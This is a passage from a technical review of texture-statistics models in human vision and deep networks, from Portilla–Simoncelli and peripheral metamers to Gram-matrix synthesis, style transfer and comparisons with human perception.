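Portilla and Simoncelli also ran the model on images not usually considered textures, including a face and a crowd. The results had convincing local detail in a jumbled layout. Some vision scientists think that human vision does something similar away from the centre of gaze, with the brain keeping only texture statistics for each patch of the periphery. In peripheral vision, people can see that there is print on a page but cannot read it.

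Jeremy Freeman and Simoncelli turned this idea into a testable model in 2011. They computed much the same statistics as before, but averaged them over many overlapping regions instead of the whole image. The regions grow in proportion to their distance from the centre of gaze, and averaging over larger regions discards more of the image's layout. The model's "scaling" is the ratio of a region's diameter to its distance from the centre. At a scaling of 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the centre is about 5 degrees across.

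Receptive fields in the brain grow in the same way, and each visual area has its own ratio. Freeman and Simoncelli combined measurements from monkeys and estimated the ratio at 0.21 for V1, 0.46 for V2 and 0.84 for V4, a later area. So if people lose information by pooling in a particular area, the largest scaling that still produces metamers should reveal which area it is.

They made several synthetic versions of each of four photographs. Four people fixed their gaze on the centre of the screen and saw two synthetic versions of the same photograph for 200 milliseconds each, then saw one of them again and said which it was. They began to do better than chance at a scaling of about 0.48, close to the value for V2. With a simpler model, which pooled only the energy in each band, the critical scaling was 0.26, close to the value for V1. Doubling the viewing time, or using an arrow to direct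 attention to where the images differed most, generally improved people's scores but did not significantly change the critical scaling. This would be expected if the limit comes from receptive field size rather than effort.

### Comparing with the original

Observers in that experiment never saw the original photographs. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, point out that two synthetic images can be hard to tell apart for trivial reasons. For example, two patches of white noise with the mean and contrast of a street scene look like each other but not like a street. Comparing synthetic images with the original is a fair test of the theory, because the original has the same statistics. If the brain keeps only those statistics, all the images should look the same.

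Wallis and colleagues used Freeman and Simoncelli's code on 20 new photographs. Ten were "scene-like", with faces, text, buildings or long edges, and ten were "texture-like", with grass, gravel or fur. Eight people saw three images in a row, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. The estimated critical scalings were:

| Comparison | Scene-like | Texture-like |
|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic images | 0.28 | 0.37 |
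| Original and synthetic image | 0.22 | 0.36 |

At a scaling of 0.5, everyone could tell originals from copies for both kinds of photograph. The 0.22 for scenes is an extrapolation, because copies could only be synthesised down to a scaling of 0.25, and people still spotted them at that scaling. For two photographs the fitted value was about 0.14, and even this appears to be too high, judging by the data. These two photographs matter most because, if the visual system uses the same pooling regions for every image, a visible difference in any one image is enough to rule out a region size.

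With two synthetic images, the evidence that content mattered was weak, which agrees with the 2011 result. Wallis and colleagues think that when every image looks distorted, the task becomes recognising a particular pattern of distortion. People also never did very well in this condition, so its critical scalings are less certain.

The difference between scenes and textures could have been an artefact in two ways. First, the synthesis matched its targets less closely for the scene-like photographs, but when Wallis and colleagues removed the four worst matches, the values were 0.24 and 0.36, almost as far apart as before. Second, they had sorted the photographs partly by how easily people spotted distortions in a pilot study, which could itself have produced the difference. They therefore ran a second experiment with images chosen without those results, in which they replaced one circular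 patch, centred 6 degrees from the point of gaze, with matched texture. In texture-like regions, people detected the patch at near chance levels even when its radius was almost 5 degrees. In scene-like regions, they readily detected the three largest of the four patch sizes. Only four people took part, two of them authors, but the difference was large.

Defenders of pooling in V2 can still argue that the pooling regions are right but the statistics are wrong, and that better statistics would produce true metamers at the V2 scaling. Wallis and colleagues tried this with features from VGG-19, and people could still tell the copies from the originals, more easily for scenes than for textures. They concede that some unknown set of statistics might succeed. But this defence, like an open-ended list of textons, is hard to refute, because someone can always propose a new set when the last one fails.

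They also grant that comparing synthetic images with each other may help isolate one stage of processing, since it removes all the structure that the model leaves out. Other experiments have found that texture statistics distinguish the responses of V2 neurons from those of V1 neurons. The 2011 result may therefore be informative about V2 but wrong about how scenes look. Freeman and Simoncelli had also written that their synthetic images appeared nearly identical to the original at the right scaling, but comparison with the original contradicted this.

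Wallis and colleagues suspect that the differences people notice but the statistics miss have to do with how vision divides a scene into objects and surfaces. After the experiment, they counted the junctions in their photographs, the places where contours meet, and found that images with more junctions tended to have lower critical scalings (correlations of −0.54 for T-junctions and −0.63 for L-junctions). This evidence is tentative because there were only 20 images and the hypothesis was also formed after the experiment.

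### Crowding

Crowding is the difficulty of identifying an object among nearby clutter, especially away from the centre of gaze. Under Bouma's rule, neighbours interfere if they are closer to the object than about half the object's distance from the centre of gaze. Pooling explains this because a pooling region of that size would mix the object's features with those of its neighbours.

The explanation works well for rows of three letters. Freeman and Simoncelli had people name the middle letter when it was 6 degrees from the centre of gaze, then name it while looking directly at synthetic versions of the same rows. At a scaling of 0.5, people named the letter correctly about as often in both conditions. The synthetic letters were too easy to read at a scaling of 0.4 and too hard at 0.6.

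Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Bouma's window*, concentrate on displays in which distant elements affect performance. The viewer sees a vernier, two short vertical lines with a slight sideways offset, and has to say which way it goes. Putting a square around the vernier makes this much harder, as pooling predicts, but adding more squares on either side gradually makes it easier again. The full row spans 17 degrees, and elements as far as 8.5 degrees away help people see an offset of less than 200 arcseconds, over a hundred times smaller than that distance. Layout also matters, since shifting the middle row in displays with three rows of squares and stars strongly changes performance.

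Doerig and colleagues call this "uncrowding", and tested many models on displays that produce it. They computed Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics over the whole display for 40 stimuli, and ran some of these stimuli through the Texture Tiling Model, which uses overlapping local regions like those of Freeman and Simoncelli. Both models reproduced crowding, but extra squares didn't make the offset easier to see in either model.

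Doerig and colleagues judged the synthetic images by eye, which is a weakness. But that and a bad choice of settings probably don't explain the models' failure, because it follows from how the models work. If a model uses one region for the whole display, every added square puts more irrelevant structure into the same averages. If it uses local regions, a distant square never shares a region with the vernier, so it can't directly improve what the model keeps about the vernier. Models did much better if they first grouped elements into objects and let only members of the same group interfere. In such a model, a row of squares can form its own group and not interfere with the vernier. Ruth Rosenholtz, who helped develop the texture account of crowding, is one of the paper's authors.

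### Predicting brain responses

Even when texture statistics fail to match what people see, they can describe much of what visual areas respond to. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023) tested this in *A Texture Statistics Encoding Model Reveals Hierarchical Feature Selectivity*, using brain scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, most of them about three times.

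The scans divide the brain into cubes 1.8 millimetres wide, called voxels. For each voxel, Henderson and colleagues computed 641 texture statistics of every photograph within a candidate region of the visual field, and fitted a weighted sum of them to the voxel's responses. They repeated this for 1,456 regions of different sizes and positions, kept the region that gave the best predictions, and measured its accuracy on photographs not used for fitting. This model is more flexible than one with a fixed scaling because the region is selected separately for each voxel.

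The statistics predicted responses throughout visual cortex, including areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. Predictions were most accurate in the early and middle areas. Henderson and colleagues also measured the unique contribution of each kind of statistic. Simple statistics, such as the mean energy of a band, best explained responses in the early areas, while correlations between bands contributed progressively more towards the higher areas.

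This was a test of prediction, so it does not show that the areas compute these statistics. Photographs of faces differ in texture from photographs of streets, so texture would partly predict the responses of a voxel that responds to faces for some other reason. Two different images that share their statistics also cannot affect the result unless both are in the collection. Portilla and Simoncelli had made the same objection to judging texture models by how well they classify photographs, because two images that match exactly in the statistics but look different are very unlikely to turn up unless somebody constructs them.

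## The Gram matrix of an image-recognition network

Portilla and Simoncelli took their filters from vision science and found their statistics by trial and error. Gatys and colleagues instead used the filters of VGG-19, a network trained to classify objects in photographs, and a single kind of statistic, the channel Gram matrix. Although classifying objects has no obvious connection to synthesizing textures such as gravel or bark, the resulting textures looked clearly better than those from Portilla and Simoncelli's wavelet model.

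### Synthesis from VGG-19

The method is another form of matched synthesis:

1. Run the original image through VGG-19 and compute the Gram matrix of each chosen layer.
2. Run an image of white noise through the same network and compute its matrices.
3. Add up the differences between the two sets of matrices in a single number, the loss.
4. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel of the noise image, and change the pixels so that the loss falls.
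5. Repeat with the changed image until the loss stops falling.

Step 4 uses backpropagation, the calculation that normally trains a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. For a layer l with N channels and M positions, the loss is

E_l = 1/(4N²M²) · Σ_ij (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)²,

where G comes from the original and Ĝ from the new image. The total loss is L = Σ_l w_l E_l, with a weight of 1 for each layer in use and 0 for the rest. Gatys and colleagues also rescaled the network so that each channel's activation averages 1 over many images and positions. This doesn't change the network's output, and it stops a channel from dominating the loss just because its activations are large.

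Copies that match only the first layer's Gram matrix have little structure and look much like noise with the same power spectrum as the original. Each further layer adds structure on a larger scale, because its units respond to larger patches of the image. When all layers up to the fourth pooling layer are matched, copies of natural textures are almost indistinguishable from the originals. Adding later layers brings no improvement.

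A layer with N channels contributes N(N + 1)/2 distinct numbers, which adds up quickly. Gatys and colleagues tried several smaller versions:

| Statistics matched | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices of all layers up to pool4 | about 852,000 | Almost indistinguishable copies |
| Gram matrices of the first layer and pool1 to pool4 | about 177,000 | Hardly any loss of quality |
| The same five layers, reduced to 64 principal components each | about 10,000 | Little further loss |
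| Channel means of the same five layers | 1,024 | "Interesting textures" |

Principal components are the weighted sums of channels that vary most. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 pixel values, and the largest version of the summary contains over four times as many numbers. New textures are still possible, partly because many of these numbers are redundant and partly because the optimiser only matches them approximately. The version with 10,000 numbers is much smaller than the image, so it is better evidence that a summary can capture a texture.

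### Reading objects from the matrices

Gatys and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's Gram matrices, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers' accuracy rose from layer to layer, and at the last pooling layer, pool5, it nearly matched the full network's, even though images synthesised from a photograph's Gram matrices are scrambled versions of it.

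The synthesis stopped at pool4 and the best classifier used pool5, but this probably doesn't explain why the two results differ. Berger and Memisevic included pool5 in a synthesis from an image of 264 by 264 pixels, which is small enough for a pool5 unit to respond to all of it, and the result was still mostly unstructured.

Gatys and colleagues gave the better explanation, which is that a classifier doesn't need the layout. Suppose some channels respond to fur, some to ears and some to wet noses. Their entries in the Gram matrix can identify a dog whether or not the nose is below the ears. ImageNet's categories differ in their parts and surfaces, and the classifier never had to tell a dog from the same dog with its parts rearranged. Its accuracy shows that averaging over positions preserves the object's category, but is little evidence of whether it preserves the object's shape.

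### What a match compares

The Gram matrix became famous through style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced later in 2015. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a painting, such as a Picasso. It adds a second loss, which compares the new image's activations with the photograph's at every position in one layer. This loss preserves the photograph's layout, while matching the painting's Gram matrices reproduces its colours, textures and strokes.

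It was unclear why a table of products should represent style. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, answered this by rewriting the loss. Let f_k be the list of all channels' activations at position k in the new image, and s_m the same list at position m in the painting. If the two Gram matrices are G and A, expanding the square gives

Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)² = Σ_ij G_ij² + Σ_ij A_ij² − 2 Σ_ij G_ij A_ij.

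The last sum, written out in activations, is

Σ_ij G_ij A_ij = Σ_k Σ_m Σ_ij F_ik F_jk S_im S_jm = Σ_k Σ_m (f_k · s_m)².

The second step works because, for a fixed pair of positions, the sums over i and j separate into two identical factors, each equal to f_k · s_m. The other two sums simplify in the same way, so

Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)² = Σ_k Σ_m [(f_k · f_m)² + (s_k · s_m)² − 2(f_k · s_m)²].

Apart from a constant, this is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two sets of samples. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two samples are, to compare the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. Here the samples are activation vectors, one per position, and the kernel is (x · y)².

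The kernel determines which differences the discrepancy can detect. The kernel (x · y)² = Σ_ij (x_i x_j)(y_i y_j) is the ordinary dot product of two longer lists, one containing every product of two entries of x and the other every product of two entries of y. The discrepancy is the distance between the averages of these lists over the two sets of activation vectors. It is therefore zero whenever the two sets have the same average pairwise products, even if their distributions have quite different shapes.

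Reversing the sign of every activation, for example, leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, as *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out. This hardly matters for the standard VGG-19, because its rectified activations are never negative. But a version with batch normalisation, which centres activations on zero, gives much worse style transfer, and the paper suggests that the Gram matrix's insensitivity to this reversal is a major reason.

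Li and colleagues also tried other kernels. A linear kernel, x · y, compares only the channel means. It transferred style about as well as the Gram matrix, although it produced thicker strokes in the deeper layers. They concluded that style transfer doesn't need second-order statistics.

That conclusion doesn't seem to extend to making textures from noise. Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, found that Gram matrices generally gave better textures than means. When Berger and Memisevic matched only the diagonal of the matrix, parts of different objects blended together, because the diagonal doesn't constrain which channels are active together. Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues (2020), in *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis*, warn against judging a texture statistic by style transfer.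 They found that two losses that were state of the art for style transfer made worse textures than the Gram matrix. In style transfer the photograph already provides the layout, so a weak statistic can do well.

### Means, variances and unstable textures

The Gram matrix also mixes up means and variances. For a single channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the relation in the first section between the matrix, the covariance and the means reduces to

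G/M = σ² + μ².

Risser and colleagues illustrate the problem with two activation patterns. One is 0.707 everywhere, so μ² = 0.5 and σ² = 0. The other is 0 over half the image and 1 over the other half, so μ² = 0.25 and σ² = 0.25. Both give G/M = μ² + σ² = 0.5, although the first has no contrast and the second has the most possible for values between 0 and 1. Any μ and σ on a circle of radius 0.707 give the same matrix.

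With more channels, the matrix also constrains how they vary together, which might have removed this freedom. Risser and colleagues tested whether a linear transformation and a shift could give a set of activation vectors new variances of their choosing without changing its Gram matrix. For 64 channels, the transformation and shift together have 4,160 adjustable numbers and have to satisfy only 2,144 equations. The researchers ran many random cases with up to 64 channels and found a solution every time. The calculation assumes that any set of activations has an image that produces it, which isn't true of a real network, especially with several layers to match at once. An actual synthesis may therefore have less freedom than the matrix permits.

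The textures do show the fault, though, because their brightness and contrast drift from one region to another. The drift gets worse as the output gets larger. Careful tuning can hide it in small images, and Risser and colleagues note that papers on neural texture synthesis usually show outputs at most slightly larger than the original.

One simple change is to subtract a constant from the activations before computing the matrix. *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) reports that this consistently improved style transfer, with the best results when the shift centred the activations on zero. In the rescaled VGG-19, that means subtracting 1, which separates the two patterns above. The average square becomes 0.086 for the uniform pattern and 0.5 for the divided one. However, a uniform activation of 0.293 also has an average square of 0.5 after the shift, so it now matches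 the divided pattern.

Risser and colleagues' own solution was to match each channel's whole histogram, the share of positions at which its activation falls in each bin of values. Comparing two histograms directly gives the optimiser no useful gradient, because a tiny change in an activation usually leaves it in the same bin. They therefore remapped the new image's activations to match the original's histogram, and penalised the distance between the activations before and after remapping.

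Matching each channel's histogram fixes its mean, variance and every higher moment, but relations between channels are still constrained only by the pairwise products in the Gram matrix. Histograms alone gave stable brightness but sometimes broke up small structures. Combining histograms with Gram matrices gave the best textures and took about 700 rounds of optimisation, whereas the original method was sometimes still unstable after 1,000.

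Heitz and colleagues went further and matched the joint distribution of all the channels. Their "sliced Wasserstein" loss treats each image's activation vectors at a layer as a cloud of points, one for each position. It projects both clouds onto a random direction, which gives one number per point, then sorts the two lists and takes the average squared difference between them. It repeats this for many directions. In the one-channel example, with four positions, the sorted lists are (0.707, 0.707, 0.707, 0.707) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their average squared difference is 0.293, while the Gram loss is 0.

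If the sorted lists agree in every direction, the two clouds are identical. The loss therefore covers statistics of every order that combine activations at the same position. As expected, minimising it also reduced the Gram loss, but the reverse did not reliably hold. The textures were uniformly sharp and didn't depend on the size of the original, but producing them took about 1.7 to 2.8 times as much computation.

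### Brick walls and other regular patterns

Gatys and colleagues' method also fails on very regular textures such as brick walls, producing images that look like brick but lack the even rows. Higher-order statistics don't solve this. Heitz and colleagues show that their loss cannot reproduce a checkerboard of activations, for the same reason that no statistic of single positions could distinguish the striped and halved patterns in the first section.

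Berger and Memisevic's shifted Gram matrices, which do separate those two patterns, address this. They use both sideways and vertical shifts, and for a shift of δ positions in one direction the entries are

G_ij(δ) = (1/M) Σ_k F_i(k) F_j(k + δ).

The useful distance depends on the texture. For their brick wall and the pool2 layer, shifts of 4 or 8 positions worked well. Shifts of 16 or 32 didn't help, because 16 positions in that layer correspond to 64 pixels, which is beyond the neighbouring bricks. They used the same set of shifts for every image, from 2 to 64 positions in pool1 and from 2 to 8 in pool4, rather than search for the right distance each time. The unnecessary shifts did no visible harm, although the extra terms made synthesis take about 80% longer. In the synthesised images, bricks stayed in rows, and a face still had level eyes and a chin below its mouth.

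These are still second-order statistics, but they add many new pairs of variables, taken from different places. A shifted matrix isn't symmetric, so it has N² separate entries, and the recommended set comes to about 2.3 million numbers for an image with 442,368 pixel values. Berger and Memisevic saw no loss of variety in the results, but a set with about five times as many numbers as the image is hard to call a summary.

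Heitz and colleagues instead gave each position a tag, which acts as an extra channel. For a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, the tag could be the pixel's coordinates within its 20-pixel tile. The activations then have to match separately for each tag, which restores the regularity. The user supplies the missing layout information, since the tag encodes a period that someone has already worked out. *Long Range Constraints for Neural Texture Synthesis Using Sliced Wasserstein Loss* (2022) later added long-range constraints to the loss.

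### What the network contributes

Gatys and colleagues had concluded that the trained filters were crucial, because synthesis failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights. A year later, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), including Gatys and Bethge from the earlier team, overturned this in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*. They used a single layer of rectified filters with random weights and got textures that they judged better than those of Portilla and Simoncelli. They suspect that the earlier attempt failed because the optimiser stopped too soon, which they prevented by multiplying the loss by ten million.

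They compared random filters with several principled sets, including waves of different frequencies and typical patches from photographs, and the random filters did as well or better. The best version had 1,024 filters in eight sizes, from 3 by 3 to 55 by 55 pixels, and often rivalled VGG-19. In a separate test on ten textures, distances between the Gram matrices of random layers separated patches of different textures about as well as VGG-19's did, while distances between raw pixels did not separate them.

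Random filters can work in a Gram matrix because the variety of their measurements of each neighbourhood matters more than whether those measurements are meaningful. Rectification is essential because without it the matrix would contain only pixel correlations. The filters also overlap, so each patch constrains its neighbours, and structure can extend far beyond the size of any one filter.

The large number of statistics also helps. A layer with 1,024 channels has a Gram matrix with 524,800 distinct entries, and the largest layers that Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues tried, with 3,267 channels, have over 5 million. With so many constraints, the original image may be the only exact match. They acknowledge this and report that some deeper random networks reproduced the original exactly. Samples from their best model differed visibly from one another, but less than VGG-19's did. A good-looking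 texture is weaker evidence for a statistic if matching that statistic almost requires copying the original image.

The random filters did especially well on brick walls and grids. For the grids, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found that images made with random filters matched VGG-19's Gram matrices better than images made by optimising for those matrices directly. The optimiser had therefore missed a better match. Some of VGG-19's failures on regular patterns thus come from the search, and don't prove that the Gram matrices lack the information needed to reproduce them.

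Results also vary between trained networks. Gatys and colleagues got poorer textures, overlaid with a faint grid, from a network similar to AlexNet, an earlier image classifier with larger filters. De Paolis and colleagues ran the same algorithm on several more recent networks, and some produced visibly better textures than others. Better object recognition doesn't guarantee better results, since the ResNet family outperforms VGG at classification but does much worse at style transfer.

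*Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) traced this to ResNet's residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The experiments used randomly initialised networks to rule out training as the cause. Removing the connections from a ResNet drastically improved its style transfer, and adding them to a network resembling VGG ruined it.

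Their explanation starts from the formula for a residual block,

F_new = ReLU(R(F_old) + F_old),

where R is the block's own computation and ReLU sets negative values to 0. F_old is never negative, so a large activation stays large unless R happens to produce a large negative value in the same place. Peaks therefore tend to grow with depth, until a few channels dominate the layer. The squared loss then exaggerates them. If one channel's activations are ten times as large as another's, its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix is 100 times as large, and the same percentage error in that entry adds 10,000 times as much to the loss. The optimiser spends its effort on a few strong patterns and neglects the rest.

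To fix this, Wang and colleagues left the network unchanged but passed its activations through a softmax, a function that evens out the peaks, before computing the losses. In a survey, online workers preferred the smoothed version of a trained ResNet to the ordinary one in 83% of choices, and to the standard VGG-19 in 67%. ResNet's activations therefore contain enough information about style, but the ordinary Gram loss doesn't capture it well. Most of the evidence comes from style transfer, though smoothing also produced more varied patterns in a texture synthesised from noise.

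Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying all the activations by a small constant, below 0.1, also worked, which suggests that peaks are only part of the explanation. This scaling shrinks every entry of the Gram matrix by the same factor, so it cannot even them out. But it changes the overall size of the style loss, and therefore the balance against the content loss and the behaviour of the optimiser, which had already made the difference between failure and success for random filters.

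## Whether Gram matrices group textures as people do

The researchers who made most of the textures in the previous section judged the results themselves. In 2017, Wallis, Funke and colleagues instead ran a controlled experiment, reported in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features*. They measured how often observers could tell real textures from copies. Some copies had the same channel Gram matrices as the original, and others had the same Portilla–Simoncelli statistics.

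### Telling copies from originals

The experiment used 12 greyscale photographs of textures, such as gravel, carpet and roof tiles, and ten copies of each photograph from every model. On each trial, an observer saw three patches around a central spot and tried to pick the one produced differently from the other two. Two patches came from the original and one from a copy, or the reverse, so just looking for the most natural patch didn't help. All three showed different parts of their images, so observers had to compare the textures rather than match details. Guessing would be correct one time in three.

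Ten volunteers and two of the authors took part. In the brief condition, the patches appeared for 200 milliseconds, 3 degrees from the centre of gaze. In the inspection condition, they stayed for 2 seconds and observers could look straight at them. The table shows how many of the 12 textures had copies that observers could not tell from the original.

| Model | Numbers matched | Brief view | Inspection |
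|---|---|---|---|
| Portilla–Simoncelli | about 1,000 | 11 | 4 |
| VGG-19 Gram matrices | about 175,000 (four layers) or 306,000 (five) | 10 | 9 |

The extra numbers in the Gram matrices made no difference away from the centre of gaze but a large difference at the centre. Balas had already found half of this pattern in similar tasks with the Portilla–Simoncelli model. His observers answered correctly about 40% of the time in brief peripheral views, and 85% to 90% of the time with unlimited viewing time.

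The three textures that VGG-19 failed to match under inspection were a metal floor, roof tiles and a pile of candy. *Visual Processing and Latent Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Funke, 2023) reprints the study with its results for each image. The metal and the tiles have a regular pattern that repeats across the whole picture, and copies of them became much harder to spot once the synthesis also matched the image's power spectrum. The spectrum adds 32,768 numbers, which contain the same information as the correlations between pixels at every distance. It is a second-order statistic like the Gram matrices, but computed on pixels instead of network activations. One author could still pick out the metal copies, and matching the spectrum seemed to make the copies of beans, bricks, flowers and grass slightly worse.

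No model could reproduce the picture of candy, in which large, glossy sweets overlap and their shading suggests depth. VGG-19's copies looked glossy too, but lost the structure of the pile. The sweets may be too large for the filters at some important layer, although rescaling the picture didn't seem to help. Overlapping objects also make a picture more like a scene, and Wallis and colleagues later found that VGG-19's texture features fail on scenes.

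The matrices contain more numbers than the image has pixels (65,536), so the method might have reproduced the original in a shifted position. Observers would not have noticed, because every patch they saw came from a different place. To check, the researchers searched each original for the best match to patches of its copies. The copies resembled the original no more closely than parts of the original resembled each other.

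A score near chance is still weaker evidence of a good copy than it seems. Each combination of image, model and viewing condition had only about 100 trials, half of them from the two authors, so the experiment could easily miss an advantage of several percentage points over guessing. Some photographs also vary from place to place. In the flowerbed, for example, the flowers get smaller with distance, so two patches of the same photograph can look less alike than an original and a copy. This variation lowers observers' scores without improving the copies.

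The copies also aren't metamers, because people could probably see that all three patches differed. They passed as samples of the same texture, a property the researchers call "categorical losslessness".

### Sorting textures into named classes

Textures that people group together may not have similar Gram matrices, even if images with the same matrices look like the same texture. For example, people call both broad and narrow stripes "striped", but the two patterns can have very different matrices, each of which describes its pattern accurately. In September 2026, de Paolis and colleagues published a test of whether distances between Gram matrices match such groupings.

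Their images were 5,640 photographs in 47 classes of 120, with labels such as "striped", "bumpy" and "woven". The collection goes with a vocabulary of texture attributes that Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Filter Banks for Texture Recognition, Description, and Segmentation*, describe as human-interpretable. The 12 networks had all learned to classify objects in ImageNet: AlexNet, Inception-v3, two VGGs, three DenseNets and five ResNets. The analysis had four steps:

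1. Compute the Gram matrix of every photograph at five layers of each network.
2. At each layer, measure the Euclidean distance between the matrices of every two photographs, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries.
3. Merge the photographs step by step into 47 clusters, without using the labels.
4. Compare the clusters with the 47 labelled classes.

The comparison used mutual information, which measures how much learning a photograph's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class. For classes x and clusters y,

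MI = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Scores could range from 0 bits, for clusters unrelated to the classes, to log₂ 47 (about 5.5) bits, for clusters that matched them perfectly. The best layers scored about 2.7 bits, equivalent to narrowing 47 equally likely classes down to about seven. Scores generally rose with depth, and in most networks the last of the five layers scored highest.

De Paolis and colleagues conclude that the Gram representation is "far from perfect". It clearly contains information about the classes, but its flaws are only one of several possible reasons why the score reached only half the maximum.

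The labels are words, and people choose words for reasons other than appearance. A basket might be "braided" or "woven", and annotators could give an image more than one attribute, although each image ended up in a single class. Nobody in the study sorted the photographs by appearance, so there is no human score to compare with the 2.7 bits, and such a score might be well below 5.5 bits.

Euclidean distance is also a questionable measure of similarity between Gram matrices, because it is sensitive to contrast. Doubling every activation multiplies the whole matrix by four. Suppose that one channel responds to stripes and another to dots, and that they are never active together, so that only the two diagonal entries matter:

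| Photograph | Stripe channel | Dot channel |
|---|---|---|
| Faint stripes | 2 | 0 |
| Bold stripes | 8 | 0 |
| Faint dots | 0 | 2 |

The two striped photographs are 6 apart, while the faint stripes and faint dots are only 2.8 apart. Clustering by these distances would group the faint patterns together. Comparing only the proportions of the entries in the same matrices would group the stripes together.

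The clustering procedure, Ward's method, adds errors of its own. At each step it merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters, and it never undoes a merger. With exactly 47 clusters, a class with two visually distinct groups may take up two of them, leaving other classes to share a cluster.

The choice of layers probably mattered too. Texture synthesis matches several layers at once, but the clustering used one layer at a time. In most networks, de Paolis and colleagues took activations from batch-normalisation layers. Activations there can be negative, so it matters that the Gram matrix is insensitive to reversed signs. In seven of the networks, the first layer they used comes before any rectification, so its Gram matrix depends only on pixel means and pairwise correlations. This could explain some of the improvement with depth.

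None of these explanations has been ruled out. Training a linear readout on the labels would be a fairly simple experiment to help test them, since the readout could learn to ignore contrast and give more weight to the useful entries. Gatys and colleagues' readout identified objects almost as well as the full network did, so a Gram matrix can contain category information that unweighted distances don't reflect. The 2.7 bits are therefore mainly a result about distances between Gram matrices, and only weak evidence of a limit on what the matrices contain.

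### Brain-Score

De Paolis and colleagues also wanted to know whether networks that resemble the visual system more closely have more human-like texture representations. They used Brain-Score, a collection of benchmarks for object-recognition networks. Some measure how well a network's activations predict neural responses in V1, V2, V4 and IT, a later area in the same pathway. Others measure how closely its object-recognition behaviour matches people's.

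They correlated each network's best clustering score with seven Brain-Score measures. All seven correlations were negative, from −0.03 to −0.26, but none was statistically significant. They found this surprising and concluded that object-recognition networks lack mechanisms that texture perception needs.

Twelve networks are too few to rule out a relationship. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The networks also aren't independent, since eight of them are ResNets or DenseNets.

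The Brain-Score values look erratic. ResNet-50 scores 0.326 on the neural benchmarks, while ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, deeper versions of the same design, score 0.081 and 0.044. Their behavioural scores are similar to ResNet-50's or higher. Two such extreme values can strongly affect a correlation across 12 points. The data count against a strong positive relationship, a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim of "no connection".

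### Vision transformers and human confusions

If convolutional networks are the problem, a different architecture might do better. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. Its attention layers let every token draw on information from any other, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared VGG-19 with three transformers: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINO-v2, which learned without labels; and iGPT, which learned to predict the next piece of an image.

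They made three synthetic versions of each of the 5,640 texture photographs. The simplest was a black-and-white texture that shared only one of Victor and Conte's 2×2 block statistics with the photograph, the one that was most extreme in that photograph. The others came from Portilla and Simoncelli's model and from Gatys and colleagues' method with VGG-19.

Next, they tested whether each network kept the same neighbours across versions. If two photographs produce similar activations, their synthetic versions should too. The measure was information imbalance. For each of N images, find its nearest neighbour in one set of activations, A, and look up that neighbour's rank in the other set, B, where rank 1 means nearest. Then

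Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) × (sum of the N ranks).

If both sets have the same nearest neighbours, every rank is 1 and the result is 2/N, which is almost 0. If the sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the result is about 1. The researchers averaged the two directions and often reported 1 minus the result, so that high values mean agreement.

In CLIP, agreement between the photographs, the Portilla–Simoncelli textures and the Gatys textures was at least 0.9. Agreement between these three and the black-and-white textures was about 0.35. The other transformers showed the same pattern. In VGG-19, the highest agreement between any two versions was about 0.1.

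Fifty-one people recruited online saw three greyscale images for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. All three images came from the same labelled class, but two were of one type (for example, photographs) and one was of another. People easily separated the black-and-white textures from the rest but often confused the other three types. Across the six possible pairs of types, human accuracy correlated with information imbalance at 0.94 for iGPT and 0.96 for both CLIP and DINO-v2, with p-values below 0.01. For VGG-19 the correlation was 0.66, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

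De Paolis and colleagues conclude that transformers may model human texture perception better than convolutional networks do, and that the architecture is probably the reason. The correlations are high, but each is based on only six pairs, which aren't independent. Three of the six include the black-and-white textures, so almost any measure that sets those textures apart will correlate well with human accuracy. The difference between VGG-19 and the transformers is also less certain than the p-values suggest. A rough test that treats the correlations as independent gives a p-value of about 0.16 for the difference between 0.66 and 0.96.

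Averaging over each pair of types also hides that accuracy could depend on which type was the odd one out. People were almost always right when two black-and-white textures appeared with an image of another type, but their accuracy was only moderate when a single black-and-white texture was the odd one out. The researchers suggest that accuracy depends on how much the two matching images differ from each other, which information imbalance between types doesn't measure.

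A deeper mismatch is that the human task measured how hard the versions were to tell apart, while the information imbalance measures whether images keep the same neighbours. If synthesis shifted every image's activations by the same large amount, neighbours would stay neighbours and the imbalance would be close to 0, but the activations would still separate photographs from copies perfectly. In the study, linear classifiers trained to identify classes from the activations of photographs failed on the synthetic versions, which suggests that something like this happens.

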